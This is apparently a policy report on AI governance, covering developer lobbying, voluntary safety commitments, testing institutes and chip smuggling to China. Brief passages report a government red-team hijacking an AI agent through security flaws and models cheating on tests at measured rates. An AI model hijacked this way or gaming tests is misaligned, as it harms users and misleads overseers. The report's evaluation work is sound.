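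*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that loses a developer much of its lead can still barely slow the field. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a company that stops for six weeks of the year still makes as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic also kept doing smaller-scale research during the delay.

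Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. With one wait per generation, Anthropic's policy would add 84 days and the proposed law would add 360 to 540. Under the game, one would expect this difference from a company that fears being overtaken if it waits alone. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may extend the wait.

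Tech Trenches raises the more basic problem that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot watch the training start. The prospectus makes it more credible that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. But nobody has said publicly who will check the 14 days, or who will decide whether a project counts as safety research, which the rule exempts. Embedded evaluators could do both, which would give a rival much better reason to believe Anthropic.

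### Pressure from staff

"Pacing the frontier" is also the name of an open letter from AI company staff, which Amodei links to in his September essay. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the essay followed the departure of researchers who had voiced fears that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The timing suggests that staff had some influence on him, but he gave other reasons and had been writing about the same risks for years.

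AI researchers can press their employers because companies need them and have trouble replacing them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) adds that these researchers share a fairly coherent culture, which makes it easier for them to act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The contract was small compared with Google's revenue, so Google lost little money by giving in. A later campaign against a much larger cloud contract with Israel failed, and in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests over it.

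The largest show of staff leverage came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within days. The threat had little to do with caution, and it was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. Staff who want a company to slow down rarely have such an offer, and those who own shares may lose money if they succeed.

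Staff also influence companies by choosing where to work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, then take much more interest in the practice. He calls the wider process a "race to the top". In the game, it raises the payoff of holding back alone, because the firm falls somewhat behind but gains good researchers. This is a plausible explanation for the spread of practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing risk reports. But Amodei gives no figures, and candidates who want a job may tell him what they think he wants to hear.

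Employers can make this kind of pressure risky. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right about that, evaluators will learn less from interviews.

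Staff may also lose leverage as AI does more of their work, because a threat to resign puts less pressure on a company that can replace part of the team with its own model. According to Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

### Elections and the drafting of bills

Developers can influence governments before a law exists in several ways, most bluntly by spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

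This spending can also influence lawmakers it doesn't target. A legislator who watches a colleague face a multi-million-dollar campaign may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. This effect is hard to measure because it consists largely of bills that nobody introduces.

A developer's influence is easier to trace when it changes a bill's wording. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. They dropped a proposed new agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, as Anthropic had wanted. The company then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and the governor vetoed it, but Anthropic's conditional support had changed the text more than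 OpenAI's opposition had.

Anthropic has also drafted legislation. In October 2026 Politico reported on a bill the company had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37-page text soon became public. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the department could show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these included parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025.

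Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws. In his November essay, Amodei argued that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Either public criticism changed Anthropic's position or the company had been asking Congress for weaker rules than it was willing to accept. Either way, the leak let others compare the company's private request with its public one.

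### Access and expertise as bargaining assets

Governments also need things from developers, which gives developers something to trade. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. In about half of its attempts, this let its team take control of the computer systems the agent was using.

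Both sides gained from this test, but OpenAI had chosen to allow it. An agency that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it, especially if the agency has no legal power to demand access to the next model. The EU was in this position when its officials had to negotiate over access to Anthropic's Mythos.

Governments also depend on developers for expertise. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that about 70% of people with doctorates in AI now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. Legislators who want to know whether a testing rule is practical therefore often have to ask the companies it would bind. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI and Microsoft took part in discussions on the EU's AI Act, and warn that companies may promote international rules that suit them at the expense of national regulators.

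### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that developers who ask for regulation want regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Just Security argues that the largest companies call for rules partly because they hope favorable rules will strengthen their position and raise competitors' costs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

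Fixed costs make the charge plausible. If audits and evaluators cost every frontier developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors regardless of their safety practices.

Amodei replies that his proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly insisted that rules should burden smaller companies less. Amodei also agrees with Karpf that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and says this is why he wants a law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that required risk reports and tests would constrain a company that set out to game them.

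The reply is more convincing for some provisions than for others. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would seriously set back the leading developer, because it would have to leave its best model out of its own research while competitors caught up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it. The charge fits the October draft bill much better, since the bill would have replaced state rules with a federal power that officials could use only in extreme cases. Legislators can ask each developer to publish the exact text it is lobbying for, which would let them use the industry's expertise without taking its word for which kind of provision it wants.

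## Getting voluntary safety promises kept

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise pays no fine. Customers, recruits and regulators may still hold the breach against it, but only if they notice. If a company cares only about costs, it will keep its promise when

*d* × *R* > *C*

Here *d* is the developer's estimate of the chance that outsiders will find out and agree that it broke its promise, *R* is what the damage to its reputation would then cost it, and *C* is the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose outside testing costs $10 million and a known breach would cost the developer $50 million in lost contracts and recruits. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, critics would struggle to prove a breach. With *d* at 10%, the expected loss is $5 million, so the developer would skip the tests. If it promised to publish the results of two named tests by 1 March, anyone could check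 on 2 March whether it had done so. With *d* at 80%, the expected loss is $40 million, so it would run the tests.

Governments, research groups and testing institutes can influence a company without punishing it. They can get it to make a promise specific, set a date, publish evidence or accept a comparison with its rivals.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following July. The companies promised to:

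- have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming)
- share information about risks
- protect the trained parameters of unreleased models
- reward people who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies had no obligations for the models they already sold. The commitments had no deadlines, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

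In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. They scored 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately on every indicator, and the whole group settled disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

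Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum on risks, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to share non-public information with the government. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no sound or images could not break that promise. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

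Companies scored lowest on protecting model parameters, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in the body of the paper. Only the lower figure is possible, because no company scored above two thirds, and even if the other five had all scored that much, the average would be about 21%. Some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own, and a careful company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

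The study's main weakness is that missing evidence counts as zero, so a company that acted without disclosing it gets the same score as one that did nothing. The study also relies on companies' own accounts. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The 53% is best read as the share of promises that companies could show they had kept. It doesn't measure how many of these practices began because of the promises. Wang and colleagues suggest finding that out by having companies report, six months after signing, what they have done.

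### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at or after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Signatories promised to assess risks before releasing a model, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what they would do if risks reached them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds.

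Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By September 2024 only four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days around the Paris summit. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

The deadline probably helped, because anyone could see which documents were missing and the summit gave journalists a reason to ask about them. But eight companies, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), published nothing and faced no obvious consequences.

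Publishing a framework is also much easier than committing to something in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm commitments ("we will") higher scores than loose ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

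These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so it is hard for a company to claim that better commitments are impractical.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without giving any measurable criterion. A company can therefore publish the threshold it promised in Seoul without anyone ever being able to show that the company has crossed it. Several companies also judged their risks relative to competitors' models, which would let them all lower their standards together.

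Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies wrote, and they give xAI as an example of a company whose actions differed. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds.

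The grading has other limits. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

### Comparing companies in public

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which concerns its plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or causing human extinction.

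The table compares the index with the two earlier studies for the nine companies that appear in at least two of the three.

| Company | White House promises shown to be kept, end of 2024 | Framework after Seoul, 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
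| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The companies rank in a similar order across the assessments, but their scores depend on who set the standard. Anthropic could show that it had kept 80% of the promises on a list that companies had agreed to, but it scored 34% on a list that outsiders wrote.

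The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model became too dangerous. Those pledges were the most demanding part of their Seoul commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

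Some features of the index make it less reliable. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safety, because companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised.

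Mistral, which came last, objected that the method does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it can't monitor them as closely as a company that keeps its models on its own servers. It could still have published the framework it promised in Seoul.

It is hard to tell whether public grades change what companies do. Meta rose from D to D+ after publishing a fuller framework, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching at the same time. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Grades probably influence companies most when they compete for safety-minded staff or want a regulator's trust.

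Another approach is to test the models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker from the start-up Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. In one set of 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed. A single grade for Google would hide this difference. Companies can't improve such results by writing a better policy, though they may train their models to do well on tests they know about.

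### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
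2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This improves on the earlier promises because it assigns responsibilities inside the company. Most companies had not promised that much. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks zero for involving internal auditors. It is also easy to check whether a board has such a committee.

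It is much harder to find out whether the controls are any good. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The quoted wording doesn't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings.

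Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still a good one, because the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI show that "independent" can describe both a nonprofit that publishes without the developer's consent and a consulting firm that does other business with the developer.

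The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump had set up to coordinate AI policy, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline makes it possible to check whether each company has kept this one promise. But a company could meet it by hiring an auditor and showing the auditor very little.

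### What the testing institutes can ask for

CAISI, the US testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They can ask a developer for access before release, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, technical details and enough time to run their tests. They have no general legal power to demand any of these.

Developers have several reasons to agree. The institutes have security experts, and governments know about threats that companies don't. Good relations with them may also help a developer that fears stricter measures. CSIS reports that in 2026 CAISI reached agreements on testing before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

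The launch of GPT-5.6 is the clearest recent case in which government testing affected a release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to trusted partners until 9 July so that the US government could assess its capabilities. Outsiders do not know what the assessment found or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. The Commerce Department's earlier order to Anthropic also gave the government's request more weight than a testing institute has on its own.

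The tests of ChatGPT Agent are better evidence that findings alone can change a product. CAISI found two flaws, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The decision was easy because the repair was quick and leaving the flaws open would have endangered users. An institute would find it much harder to persuade a company to hold back a model for months, and there is no well-documented case of one doing so with findings alone.

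Secrecy limits what other developers can learn from such tests. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it. There are good reasons to hide the details of an attack, but if the standard itself is secret, developers can't prepare for it and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally.

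### Why companies fall short

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about why states break promises, and their dispute helps explain these scores. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally try to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most failures to ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill to comply, or the time that change takes. They therefore favored clarifying the rules, requiring reports and offering help over punishment, which they considered rarely used and seldom useful.

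George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was high and that enforcement had little to do with it, but they thought this was largely because states sign treaties that ask for little. They defined an agreement's depth as how much it requires members to change from what they would have done anyway. If a developer already uses 4% of its computing power for safety research, a promise to use 5% is shallow and a promise to use 20% is deep. Members gain more by cheating on a deeper promise, so it needs a stronger penalty.

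The White House scores give some support to Chayes and Chayes. The two researchers who scored each company initially agreed on only 363 of 480 judgements, or 76%, although they were reading the same text. If trained readers disagree about a quarter of cases, some companies have probably misunderstood what they promised. One of the vaguest commitments is to "empower" trust and safety teams, and only two companies earned the point for it.

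Capacity may matter too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes technical guidance on safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. But these six include the largest developers, and the promises may have described only what such companies were already doing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect the same pattern.

The framework scores help separate the two explanations. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score only 39% for analysing risk. This suggests that nobody yet knows how to analyse risk well, so research and shared methods should help. The same company would score 75% for governance, but the median is 20%. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and any AI company could copy the best of its rivals. Many probably hold back because these arrangements limit what their managers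 can decide.

The retreat from pause pledges also fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors better. A company needs no special skill to pause, and the main promise was fairly clear. But as competition became closer, companies had more to lose by pausing.

But deep promises are sometimes kept. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) studied treaties against oil pollution from tankers. Many crews ignored limits on oil discharges at sea, where hardly anyone could see them. Later rules required expensive equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners installed it. Inspectors could see the equipment in port, and governments could detain ships that lacked it. The lesson for AI is to ask for something that inspectors can see before a release, and to give someone the authority to act if it is missing.

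### Turning promises into law

Legislators can add that authority later, once companies have shown that a practice is feasible. This is roughly what happened with safety frameworks, which several American states now require. CSIS finds that the state bills that passed were mostly modest ones that resembled existing industry practice. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, and under the final texts developers only have to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement. So most of these laws penalize companies for breaking fairly limited promises.

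Such laws can also discourage companies from promising more. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so a company that writes "we will stop training above this threshold" takes a legal risk it could almost entirely avoid by writing "we may consider stopping". To avoid rewarding vague language, a law has to specify what a framework must contain, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its signatories.

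Congress now has three serious proposals that would go much further. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, including whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports to Congress, might attract that much support. Even these narrower measures would help get voluntary promises kept, because outsiders would be more likely to hear of a breach.

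### A checklist for voluntary promises

The table below lists questions to ask a company before it signs. The right-hand column gives indications that a company is complying in form only.

| What to ask | Sign of empty compliance |
|---|---|
| What exactly will the company do? | It points to a policy or a team, but not to anything it did |
| By what date? | It is still "developing" the measure a year later |
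| What would it have done without the promise? | Every signatory complies at once, or some have no product the promise covers |
| Which models are covered? | The most capable model is for internal use only and falls outside the promise |
| What result would count as a failure? | The threshold is a word such as "severe", with no measurement |
| Who checks, who pays them and what can they publish? | The auditor confirms that the controls work as intended, but not that they are sufficient |
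| Who can stop a release? | The safety team can only advise, and executives can overrule it without telling anyone |
| How will the company announce changes to the promise? | A threshold disappears around the time a model reaches it, with no explanation |

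## Recognising evasion, substitution and retaliation

A target that does not want to comply has three main options. It can get the withheld goods illegally (evasion), switch to another source (substitution) or hurt the sender until it relents (retaliation). In the test *p* × *L* > *C*, evasion and substitution reduce *L*, what the target loses by refusing, while retaliation reduces *p*, the chance that the sender carries out its threat. The three can look alike from outside, because in each case the target carries on much as before, but they need different responses. For example, more inspectors can help against smuggling, while stockpiling minerals can help the sender withstand a retaliatory mineral embargo.

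Nearly all the evidence comes from American chip controls, which require no safety measures. This evidence matters to AI safety because a buyer that can get chips some other way can also ignore any safety conditions attached to them.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user or place the licence does not allow. Nobody can count diverted chips directly, so every total is an estimate. The most detailed is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that chips with the combined computing speed of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

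Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or gone missing. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of them from two cases. It then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

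The result depends mostly on what share of smuggling investigators find. Suppose a round 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions. If investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's middle guess, the true total is 600,000. If they have found 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they have found 80%, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, where catching someone once often exposes earlier offences. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

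The second estimate starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a middle figure of 700,000, against 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods share some cases. The combined range is narrower than either separate range, and probably a little too narrow.

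CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and warned that the sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable. Epoch AI borrowed much of this method for its market estimate, so the two estimates are not independent.

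Trade statistics are a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap supports the estimate but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as how each records goods in transit.

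Public documents reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named, so the findings prove the trade exists but are a poor guide to its size.

If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, a safety condition on every licensed American chip would not cover at least a third of China's computing power. Even the low end of Epoch's range is more than 380 times the amount that a data centre can now rent to a Chinese company without a licence.

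### The main prosecutions

In the largest case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor of the American company Super Micro in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. According to the indictment, he helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection after the real ones had gone to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although prosecutors seem to believe that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there.

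In October prosecutors also charged Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles, with using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. In one order, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A month earlier, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

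These cases punish middlemen, because selling controlled chips is not a crime inside China and the developer that ends up with them is usually beyond the reach of American courts. They are also slow. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* dates Lui's alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the buyers would have had the chips for about two years before the arrest.

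Smuggling profits are large enough to attract replacements for anyone the authorities catch. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, the markup on $2.5 billion of servers would be $1.25 billion before the smugglers' own costs. The threat of 20 years in prison probably deters people more than any fine, but only if they expect to get caught.

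The Megaspeed case shows how long a sender can take to act on a warning. The Singapore cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the shortfall is weaker evidence than a guilty plea would be. US officials began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026 (CBS News, *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*), 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The department also listed six affiliates (Kanchwala, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*), which makes it harder for the company to keep buying under another name.

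### Subsidiaries and rented computing abroad

Some forms of evasion are legal. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Malaysian government looked into the story. Renting chips abroad was generally legal at the time, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling figures.

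A sender that treats this as smuggling will waste its investigators' time, because the target has followed the rule. The sender must either change the rule or accept the result. The United States changed it with the November 2026 rule on rented computing.

The rule will be hard to apply where ownership is unclear, because a licence requirement that depends on a customer's parent company works only if someone can identify the parent. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership is complicated and that some of its owners may have ties to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without checks on customers' identity, the US government cannot know how China uses rented computing, let alone limit it.

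### What the Bureau of Industry and Security can enforce

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents for everything it controls, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Former officials told The Atlantic that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. Other former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. Some of these former officials may have grievances, but on 20 November the department's own inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees AI chips.

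In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries on where exports had gone or would go. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that only 54 took place before shipment. An inspector who arrives afterwards may find that chips are missing but can seldom get them back. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) puts the number of these officers at 12 in June 2025, or about 135 checks each. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* says that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

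BIS asked for $303 million for 2026, and Congress gave it $235 million. It now wants $450 million for 2027, partly to add 290 enforcement agents (Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*). The request would also raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*, though the 25 may include unfilled posts.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from Cadence, which makes chip design software. That total is also only about a quarter of the possible markup in the Super Micro case, and fines cover only the offences that agents detect.

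BIS has cut back on training and advice for exporters, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. This seems a mistake, because a supplier sees a suspicious order before any enforcement agent does. BIS could get more from its existing staff by checking the largest orders before shipment and blacklisting suspect buyers sooner.

Tighter rules can also make smuggling more profitable. When the US stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months, according to the Financial Times, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US relented. A sender that wants buyers to accept safety conditions could therefore offer a legal supply at a price smugglers cannot match. This makes sense only if the sender would rather sell under supervision than not sell at all.

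### How far Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

Substitution does more lasting damage to leverage than smuggling, because investigators can't stop it. China still makes few advanced AI chips. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 in 2025, and its leading chip at the time was roughly comparable to the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Even if each counted as a full H100, that would be less than half of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China that year.

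According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment make it costly for China to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. China also had almost no domestic supply of fast memory for AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, although they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to.

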